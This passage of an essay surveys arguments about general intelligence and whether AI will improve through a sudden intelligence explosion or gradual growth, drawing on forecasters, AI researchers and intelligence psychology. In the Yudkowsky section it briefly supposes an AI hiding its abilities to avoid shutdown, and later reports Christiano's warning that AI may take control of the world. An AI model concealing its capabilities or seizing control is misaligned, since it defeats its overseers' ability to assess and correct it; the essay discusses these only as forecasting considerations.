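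In a more recent post, Chollet rejects the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further work hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't a quantity like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

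One system can still have a higher conversion ratio than another, even if the ratio has a maximum. In 2017 Chollet wrote that there was no such thing as general intelligence, but his main objection now is that there may be little room for improvement above human level. When his foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, the best AI models scored below 1 percent. Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

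### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's 2017 essay also invokes the no-free-lunch theorem, which looks like a mathematical proof that general intelligence is impossible. The theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. Suppose an unknown function gives a yes or no answer for each of two inputs, A and B, so there are four possible functions. A predictor sees the answer for A and has to guess the answer for B. The table shows how three predictors do.

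| Answer for A | Answer for B | Guess "same as A" | Guess "opposite of A" | Always guess "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no | yes | wrong | right | right |
| no | no | right | wrong | wrong |

Every predictor, however clever, is right for two of the four functions. Once it has seen the answer for A, two functions still fit, one that gives yes for B and one that gives no, so any guess is right for exactly one of them. If all four functions are equally likely, the answer for A carries no information about the answer for B.

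The result depends on giving the four functions equal weight. Suppose A and B usually have the same answer, so that yes-yes and no-no each occur 45 percent of the time and the other two functions 5 percent each. "Same as A" is now right 90 percent of the time, "opposite of A" 10 percent, and "always yes" 50 percent. The theorem still holds, but it describes an equally weighted average, and in the real world some functions are more likely than others. For example, bread that was nourishing yesterday is usually nourishing today.

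In his reply, Yudkowsky makes the same point with coins. One predictor always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It does as well as possible if the coin has that bias, but it can't adapt to any other coin. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This is one half before any flips, and five sixths after four heads and no tails. After a couple of hundred flips, the rule does nearly as well on a 73 percent coin as the predictor built for it, and it can adapt equally well to a 7 percent coin. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

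Each of these predictors handles a wider range of regular worlds than the one before, with little loss of accuracy. If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule soon gives predictions close to 50 percent, so it loses very little by allowing for other possibilities. Some methods can therefore be much more general than others in the sense that matters, even though none is best on every conceivable problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, considered an appeal to this theorem "not a promising sign" in an argument about the limits of AI.

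### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, quarrelled publicly over the same question with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun had called general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

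Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He used "generality" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. On the chess example, he argued that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

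Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny confusing "general" with "universal" and say that humans are neither. They argue that people can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite, and that people feel general because they can't see the problems they can't deal with.

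The fraction is tiny. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so the number of functions that assign a yes or a no to each combination is 2 to the power of 1,024, which has 309 digits. But almost all of these functions are patternless lists that nobody has any reason to learn, and a scientist or a general would lose little by being unable to learn them. LeCun is right that human intelligence isn't universal, but that doesn't refute Hassabis's weaker claim.

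A better argument in the same paper is that resources are limited. A system that has to cover many tasks must divide its capacity among them, and training on one task can make it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting those shapes, achieved its results by concentrating on that one problem. The researchers acknowledge that learning several tasks together can also help when the tasks share some structure. The theorem can't settle how often it helps, so that has to be tested by experiment.

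They want AI systems that can quickly learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, and they propose to measure progress by the speed of learning. In setting this goal, they concede a good deal to the other side, because a system that could quickly learn any important task, including AI research, would have the sort of broad ability that the explosion argument requires. They disagree with Hassabis much more about what to call such a system and what to build than about what it could do.

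### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that superintelligence is possible but rejected the usual picture of it as one mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking a proof. One service could develop others on request, so the collection could do, or learn to do, anything people wanted, although no system in it was good at everything or had general goals of its own.

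The collection could also improve itself without any single system having to rewrite itself. Drexler expected AI to automate the tasks of AI research one by one. Some systems would propose network designs, others would prepare data or run tests, and better results from each would help developers build the next versions of all of them. This feedback loop would run through the industry, as one already does when chip designers use computers to design faster chips.

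Today's AI fits this picture only in part. Companies combine models with separate tools and often divide a large job among several copies, but the same general model may translate a document, design a circuit and check a proof. Buyers have also wanted agents that can carry out a long project, which suggests that customer demand may push narrow services to become broader.

Even if the critics are right that capability consists of thousands of separate skills, in Drexler's model automated research could still improve those skills in parallel, and the ones used in AI research would speed up work on the rest. The industry as a whole could therefore accelerate, even though there might be no single machine that suddenly surpasses everyone.

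## The case for growth without a sudden jump

People who believe in general intelligence can also doubt that AI will make a sudden leap. Some, like Christiano, expect steep but continuous growth, while others, like Thorstad, expect the gains to diminish.

### A worse version comes first

Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly less powerful one. That AI will still be worth a great deal of money, so companies will sell it and researchers will use it in their own work. The most powerful systems will therefore arrive in a world that earlier ones have already changed.

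*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why technologies usually develop gradually. Most combine many small innovations and usually work fairly well without some of them. One component may go very quickly from useless to working, but the whole machine improves little by little. If engineers can do something well after a year, they could usually have done it slightly less well after eleven months.

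Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. He expects it will, with an eight-year doubling also coming before a two-year one. Output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent.

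Suppose annual growth goes from 3 percent to 10, 20, 35, 60 and then 100 percent. Output nearly triples in the four years before the final year, so Christiano is right, even though the economy takes only five years to go from normal growth to doubling in a single year. If growth instead goes 3, 3, 4, 5 and then 100 percent, he is wrong.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how the speed of takeoff affects preparation. In a gradual takeoff, it would be obvious that something extraordinary was happening while there was still time to test weaker systems and persuade governments to act. In a sudden one, most people would still think transformative AI was decades away, and researchers would need to have their safety methods ready without having tried them on anything similar.

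### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to plot, but he doubts that it will look smooth by the measures people care about at the time. The same essay illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at almost nothing and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

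He also thinks the intermediate stage might not show up in economic statistics. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but a dangerous AI could act without their approval. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also pretend to be weaker than it was. In either case, economic growth would look normal until very late. These are good objections to using world output as a warning sign, but they are weaker against Christiano's underlying claim, because ability could still be rising smoothly without showing up in the statistics.

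The two also disagree about how AI ability will grow. Yudkowsky points out that some inventions have no useful worse version. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that didn't. He expects the first transformative AI to come the same way, when someone discovers how to make machines truly intelligent. Christiano replies that AI companies are looking so hard for ways to make their systems more useful that they are unlikely to leave a simple change with an enormous effect undiscovered for long.

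Yudkowsky's main argument is that recursive self-improvement makes past trends a poor guide. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he thinks it would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. In 2008 he added that a process that uses its own output to improve itself should either run out of improvements quickly or explode. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

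Christiano agrees that powerful AI will lead to runaway growth. But he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should start small. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* correctly locates the disagreement in the period shortly before AI surpasses people at all the relevant work. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect very fast progress after that point, but it doesn't establish how fast progress will be just before it. A sudden jump also requires a threshold like the one in a nuclear chain reaction, with systems just below it making a few improvements and then stalling.

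So far, events have fit Christiano's view better on this point. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, AI had already helped to double the company's pace while people were still directing much of the research. A threshold could still come later, for example when AI no longer needs human judgement about which experiments to run.

### What earlier technologies and growth rates suggest

Guns are a typical case of gradual progress. Early ones were worse than crossbows, the fifteenth-century arquebus was better in some ways and worse in others, and muskets and rifles followed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts them with aircraft and nuclear weapons, which arrived suddenly, and gives two explanations for such jumps. Few people were working on powered flight, so a small team could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The obstacle to the atomic bomb was physical,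 because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until many pieces are in place, however many people are working on them.

The first explanation hardly applies to AI, because companies are spending enormous sums on it. The second might apply, depending on whether intelligence resembles a chain reaction, and we can't learn that from the history of other technologies.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched for sudden jumps more systematically in its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation*. It measured each advance by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten events that clearly represented more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge, and a 1987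 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

The study shows that large jumps happen, but it can't show how common they are, because its researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain them. A jump on one measure may also matter very little. For example, the George Washington Bridge had a far longer span than any earlier bridge but did not transform the world economy.

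Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the history of the whole human economy as a series of periods, each with its own fairly steady growth rate. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every thousand years, and the industrial economy every fifteen years. So farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 65. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

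This figure is surprising coming from Yudkowsky's main opponent. Hanson's history counts against one small team leaving everyone else behind, since farming and industry spread across many societies, but it gives no reason to expect the next period to be slow by human standards. It also rests on only two transitions, and other people describe the same ten thousand years of output as one continuously accelerating curve without separate periods.

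Both sides can keep finding precedents. Christiano cites chess programs, which improved steadily. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent as many transactions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and criticizes it because there are enough comparisons to support any conclusion.

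The historical cases support a starting guess that a heavily funded technology will improve without a sudden jump, and they suggest what conditions an exception would need. They are much less useful for predicting how fast continuous change will be, because none of those technologies took over the work of inventing its own successor.

### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

Christiano now expects much faster AI progress than he once did. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if developers don't slow down. He was speaking for himself, though he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

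In the second of three public lectures in Toronto earlier that month, he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months before, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), though he called the data low-confidence. As evidence of recent speed, he cited a benchmark of jobs that take freelance workers around ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40 percent.

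He also said that, thanks to AI, mathematics had advanced more in October than in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning is a lot like mathematics, although it is messier and depends more on computing power. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming in the next four years.

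In the interview, Christiano said his most obvious forecasting mistake was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), a commentary on the conversation, highlights his suggestion that the world could get ten years of AI progress in one. This could happen without a sudden jump, with each month's systems only somewhat better than the last month's, but the people responsible for controlling them would still have very little time.

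These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that economic growth will provide a warning. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrives in 2027, it will arrive before any four-year doubling. Christiano's 2018 prediction could still come true if factories and power stations take several years to catch up with the technology. But the abnormal growth would then follow superintelligence, when it would be too late to prepare, much as Yudkowsky said might happen.

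In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which reproduces the lectures, Christiano says there is a "high risk" that AI systems will take control of the world within three years. He adds that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to derive a probability. His forecasts show how much the evidence of 2026 has changed a well-informed gradualist's views, but they aren't independent evidence that he is right.

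### Thorstad's reasons to expect the gains to fade

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow as fast as an intelligence explosion requires. He doesn't say an explosion is physically impossible.

Thorstad begins by pointing out how extreme the claim is. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that predicting something so unusual requires many excellent arguments, and that a short run of fast growth isn't enough. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and growth has slowed.

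This is a good reason to distrust curves that go to infinity, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite growth. Ten doublings would multiply a quantity about a thousandfold, which would be dramatic even if growth then stopped. Accelerating growth also has a precedent in the world economy, which has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years. And it would take less evidence to establish that progress will be very rapid for a few years than to establish that machines will be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

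Thorstad's second reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern.

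Each improvement in AI probably does take more work than the last, but progress would slow down only if the returns ratio were below 1, meaning that the work required grew faster than the research workforce. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, and better AI triples the workforce in the meantime, improvements still come faster.

The third reason is bottlenecks. Improving a system takes several kinds of work, and speeding up one doesn't speed up the others. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, making the thinking instantaneous only doubles their pace. Defenders of the explosion can answer that faster thinkers would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. This is plausible up to a point, but some necessary experiments take a long time to run.

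Fourth, Thorstad points to physical limits. Transistors can't keep shrinking once they approach the size of atoms, and bigger computers need more electricity. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits a great deal of intelligence from very little power. Physical limits will eventually end any intelligence explosion, but that could happen far above the human level.

His last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Hardware that doubles every two years for fifty years improves by the thirty-three-million-fold factor he questions, but intelligence need not have grown as much. In chess, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so ratings have grown only linearly as hardware has grown exponentially.

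That weakens any argument that infers gains in intelligence directly from gains in hardware. But equal steps on a rating scale can mean large differences in performance. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and another 400 points would multiply that ratio by ten again. If AI sped up the doublings, ratings would also rise faster.

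The five reasons make a strong case against assuming an explosion, which was Thorstad's purpose, but a weaker case for predicting that none will happen. They also overlap, since physical limits and waiting for experiments are two ways progress can become harder, so anyone who treats them as independent will be too confident.

### How quickly AI can spread

Even if AI improves very quickly, the world may take much longer to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think its effects could be very large, but expect them to take decades.

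Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A new method may appear overnight, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and people and organisations then need time to learn to use it and to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill, because people need evidence that a system is safe.

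*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that spreading a technology is hard but estimates that the delay could be fairly short. It gives a 25 percent chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 50 percent chance that less than ten years will. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. These estimates are one person's guesses, and they leave a 50 percent chance that the delay will be ten years or more.

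The cause of the delay also matters. A better model could quickly supply the learning abilities that Patel says today's AI lacks, but it would do less to speed up a hospital's approval process or the rebuilding of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing about jobs and economic growth. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model to write code and run experiments without first persuading hospitals or factory owners to adopt it. The feedback loop could therefore repeat several times while most of the economy was still adjusting to an earlier version. Separately from their argument about adoption, they doubt that AI could far surpass people at some important tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion.

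### Where scepticism is justified

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends a form of scepticism that accepts that AI is improving quickly. He considers three predictions: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale.

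Williams thinks sceptics may well be right about speed and scale. Self-improvement could be slower than its supporters expect, superintelligence could be weaker and more uneven, and the transformation could be more gradual. Like Thorstad, he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against the three predictions, and says the best sceptical arguments aren't objections to the predicted direction of change.

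He is impatient with sceptics who dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently announce that progress is about to stop, partly because of their forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years of AI has proved surprisingly accurate. These examples show that cautious forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be badly wrong. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because neither the tournament question nor the years covered by the scenario tested whether one would happen.

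Williams concludes that because sceptics can't rule out the faster predictions, those predictions should weigh heavily in collective decisions. That seems right, but even if the sceptics and Christiano both expect AI to surpass people eventually, their disagreement about speed matters a great deal for policy. If superintelligence is likely in 2027, governments have to decide almost at once whether to halt the most advanced research. If it is more likely in the 2040s, they could first spend years testing safety methods and negotiating treaties.

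## What human abilities show about general intelligence

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people solve problems with one ability or many, and there seems to be evidence for both. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, as they would if each person had more or less of a single ability. But people who practise one skill rarely get better at unrelated ones.

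### Why test scores go together

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and populations. They measure it with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line. Correlations between the parts of ability tests range from 0.26 to 0.69 in the research that Wai and Brown (2021) review in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*.

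Here is an invented example with four tests, whose correlations all fall in that range.

| | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Pattern puzzles | | | 0.42 |

Suppose one hidden quantity, the g factor, affects scores on all four tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. Each test's correlation with g is called its *loading*, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. This lets us calculate the loadings from the correlations between tests. If you multiply vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and with pattern puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two, you get the square of vocabulary's loading. This is 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.49 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.7 for pattern puzzles and 0.6 for mental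 rotation. Together, the four loadings reproduce all six correlations in the table. Real scores never fit this exactly, so a computer searches for the loadings that most closely reproduce the correlations.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences between people's scores that g accounts for. In the example the shares are 64, 49, 49 and 36 percent, or about half on average. g usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The rest comes from narrower abilities, from skills that only one test needs, and from luck on the day. Two verbal tests usually correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict, so most psychologists put verbal, spatial and other group abilities between g and the individual tests. g also predicts school results, job performance and income.

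Almost nobody disputes the correlations, but people disagree about what causes them. The same arithmetic will produce a common factor from any set of measurements that all correlate positively. For example, income, education and housing quality tend to go together, and a statistician could combine them into a single factor of social advantage without having found a common cause.

### Three explanations of the g factor

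The oldest explanation is that some feature of the brain affects performance on every task, and people have more or less of it. Spearman thought it was mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed or simply a bigger brain. If they are right, an engineer who found the equivalent feature in a machine could raise every ability at once by improving it. This explanation best supports the argument for an intelligence explosion. Its main weakness is that after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the feature is, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out.

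In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that abilities could be correlated without any shared cause. In their theory, *mutualism*, growth in one ability promotes growth in others as a child develops. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from a science lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more new words.

A simplified version shows how this produces correlations. Suppose a person's vocabulary and reasoning would each reach 10 points unaided, but each also gains 0.3 points for every point of the other. Both settle at about 14.3. If a second person's vocabulary would reach 20 unaided and their reasoning 10, their vocabulary settles at about 25.3 and their reasoning at about 17.6. Their reasoning ends up higher than the first person's, even though both would reach 10 unaided. In a large population where the two unaided levels vary equally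 and independently, the final scores would have a correlation of about 0.55.

This is a feedback loop, like an intelligence explosion, but it settles down because a gain in one ability produces a smaller gain in the other. If each point gained in either vocabulary or reasoning added more than a point to the other, the scores would never settle. An engineer who improved one ability in a mind like the one in the example would improve the other by about a third as much, after a delay.

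Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart on average. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor. But the study covers only two abilities over a short period, and nobody deliberately raised one ability to see whether the other would improve.

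Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another explanation, *process overlap theory*, in 2016. They think each test draws on many separate mental processes, and that nearly all tests share some of them. Someone solving a pattern puzzle has to recognise shapes, and someone reading a difficult paragraph has to know the words, but both have to keep several things in mind and ignore distractions. Scores on the two tests are correlated because both depend on these *executive processes*. In this theory, g is a result of how people perform on tests, not something in the brain that causes the performance. An engineer could improve many abilities at once by improving the executive processes, but would still have to improve shape recognition, word knowledge and everything else separately.

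Process overlap theory also has difficulties. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) re-analysed tasks that were supposed to measure executive processes, such as holding back a habitual response. It found that the tasks had general processing speed in common, which fits a shared cause at least as well as it fits process overlap. An older criticism of all such theories is that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, which is surprising if g comes from drawing on many different processes.

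All three explanations may be partly true. Correlations between test scores are a poor way to choose among them, because each was built to predict those correlations. Evidence about what happens when people learn something is more informative.

### Chess and the four cards

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied chess, which has a reputation as a test of pure intelligence. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, but the moves they considered were better. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

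Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested where this memory came from. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, and then tried to reconstruct them. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were shuffled at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

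So the master did not have an exceptional memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that years of play had taught him to see familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units, or *chunks*. Someone who can hold only about five things in mind can then remember more than 20 pieces. The master also didn't need to have seen the whole position before. In a further test, he recognised four of nine positions from published games but remembered them only slightly better than the other five.

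Three players is a very small sample, and later research corrected one of the findings. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from chess and other fields and found that experts do keep a moderate advantage on random material, probably because a few familiar chunks turn up by chance. The advantage would still come from chess knowledge, and that knowledge can be specific to certain openings. Players do about one standard deviation better in positions from openings they specialise in than in those from other openings. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes this as a grandmaster playing only at master level outside her own openings.

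General intelligence could still affect how quickly someone learns the chunks, and chess masters seem to be more intelligent than average. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that a master plays well by applying a powerful all-purpose reasoning ability to the board.

Peter Wason's *selection task* raises a similar doubt about logic. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule to test is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. Only five of the first 128 students tested got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.

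People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show what four people are drinking or how old they are. The logic is the same, but it is easier to see that you should check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and counted how often people gave each of the four standard answers. The correct answer made up 19 percent of these with abstract rules, 29 percent with everyday rules about things like transport, and 64 percent with rules about what people are allowed or obliged to do. These percentages leave out less common answers, so the share of all participants who were right is lower.

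If people reasoned by applying general rules of logic, the subject of the problem would matter much less. But the task changes along with the subject. In the drinking version people look for someone who is breaking a rule, while in the abstract version they have to work out whether a rule is true, which may be harder in itself. Some people do solve the abstract version, so people can reason about unfamiliar subjects, but much less reliably than about familiar ones.

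### Why practice rarely spreads

If performance on every task depended on one ability, and practice could strengthen that ability, practising any demanding task should help with all the others. Psychologists use the term *far transfer* for improvement on tasks unlike those practised, and they have looked for it in brain-training programs, chess lessons and music lessons.

Children who take chess lessons may do better at mathematics because they enjoy the attention or expect to improve, and not because of anything they learned from chess. Good studies therefore use an *active control group*, which spends the same time on another engaging activity. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the studies on chess, music and working-memory training, which is practice at holding information in mind. They found small to moderate benefits overall, but the benefits were smaller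 in better-designed studies.

Later work supports this conclusion. *Cognitive Training*, which combines several of these meta-analyses, found that far transfer from working-memory training, video games and music is close to zero when researchers compare the training with an active control group. There are too few good studies of chess to be as confident, but the existing ones also suggest that it doesn't transfer. Practice does help with tasks very similar to those practised. For instance, *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* found a small but significant improvement in working memory itself.

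These results are hard to reconcile with the most optimistic form of the single-ability view, in which any hard mental exercise makes a person smarter. But they don't refute a shared cause, because there could be one that practice hardly changes. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but exercising your arms won't lengthen your legs. The results are also a problem for mutualism, which implies that raising one ability should eventually raise others. Its defenders can answer that the links work slowly, over years of childhood, and that a training course has too little effect to reveal them. Wai and Brown, who reviewed the research on ability and creativity, think education can develop all mental abilities, and years of schooling are very different from a course of memory exercises.

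Two abilities can be strongly correlated, and yet improving one may do nothing for the other. This matters for the version of the explosion argument that Chalmers gives for readers who doubt general intelligence. That version needs more than a correlation between skill at making AI and the abilities people care about, because it requires those abilities to improve when skill at making AI is improved.

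### Whether ability keeps paying at the top

Many people think intelligence matters only up to a point, and that once someone is clever enough to be a scientist, success depends on hard work, imagination and luck. Chollet makes a similar argument about people with exceptionally high IQs.

The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented young Americans for decades. Most ordinary tests can't distinguish between very able children, who all get nearly everything right, so the researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam for students several years older. Distinguishing between these children matters because the top 1 percent contains more than a third of the whole range of ability, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*.

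Lubinski and Benbow, who run the study, divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, into four groups by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, the bottom group had done far better than the general population. The top group was more likely than the bottom group to have earned doctorates, published research, obtained patents and reached high incomes, so there was no sign of a point beyond which greater ability stopped mattering.

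The researchers also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, and compared them with 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University. By middle age, 15 percent of the first group and 9 percent of the second held at least one patent, compared with about 1 percent of the general population. In the first group, 44 percent had doctorates, as did 37 percent of the second, compared with under 2 percent of the general population.

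*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compared 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This partly answers the objection that children with high scores get into better universities, and that the universities make the difference.

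Other confounds are harder to remove. The study identified these children as exceptional, and many of them then took special courses. Wai and Brown report that participants who had more of these opportunities in science and mathematics later earned more doctorates and patents, even after some allowance for mathematical ability. People who became leaders in science also worked longer hours and were more interested in the subject. Talented children from poor families have fewer of these advantages, and the tests may miss them, a concern that the developmental psychologist Dona Matthews raises in Nature (2016). Encouragement, money and motivation therefore probably explain some of the apparent effect of ability.

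Even the most gifted people differ in their pattern of abilities, and that pattern matters as well as their overall level. In one group of 563 participants, those who later obtained patents tended to be stronger at spatial than verbal reasoning, while those who published in the humanities and social sciences tended to be stronger at verbal reasoning.

Even if ability explained the whole difference, that would not show that returns are proportionate, as Chalmers's argument requires. An IQ score is essentially a ranking. Someone with an IQ of 160 scores higher than all but about one person in 30,000, but that doesn't make them 14 percent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 140. Patents are also a crude measure, since a trivial one counts as much as one that starts an industry. The study is good evidence against a ceiling within the human range, but it provides very little evidence about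 what lies above that range.

### People and machines

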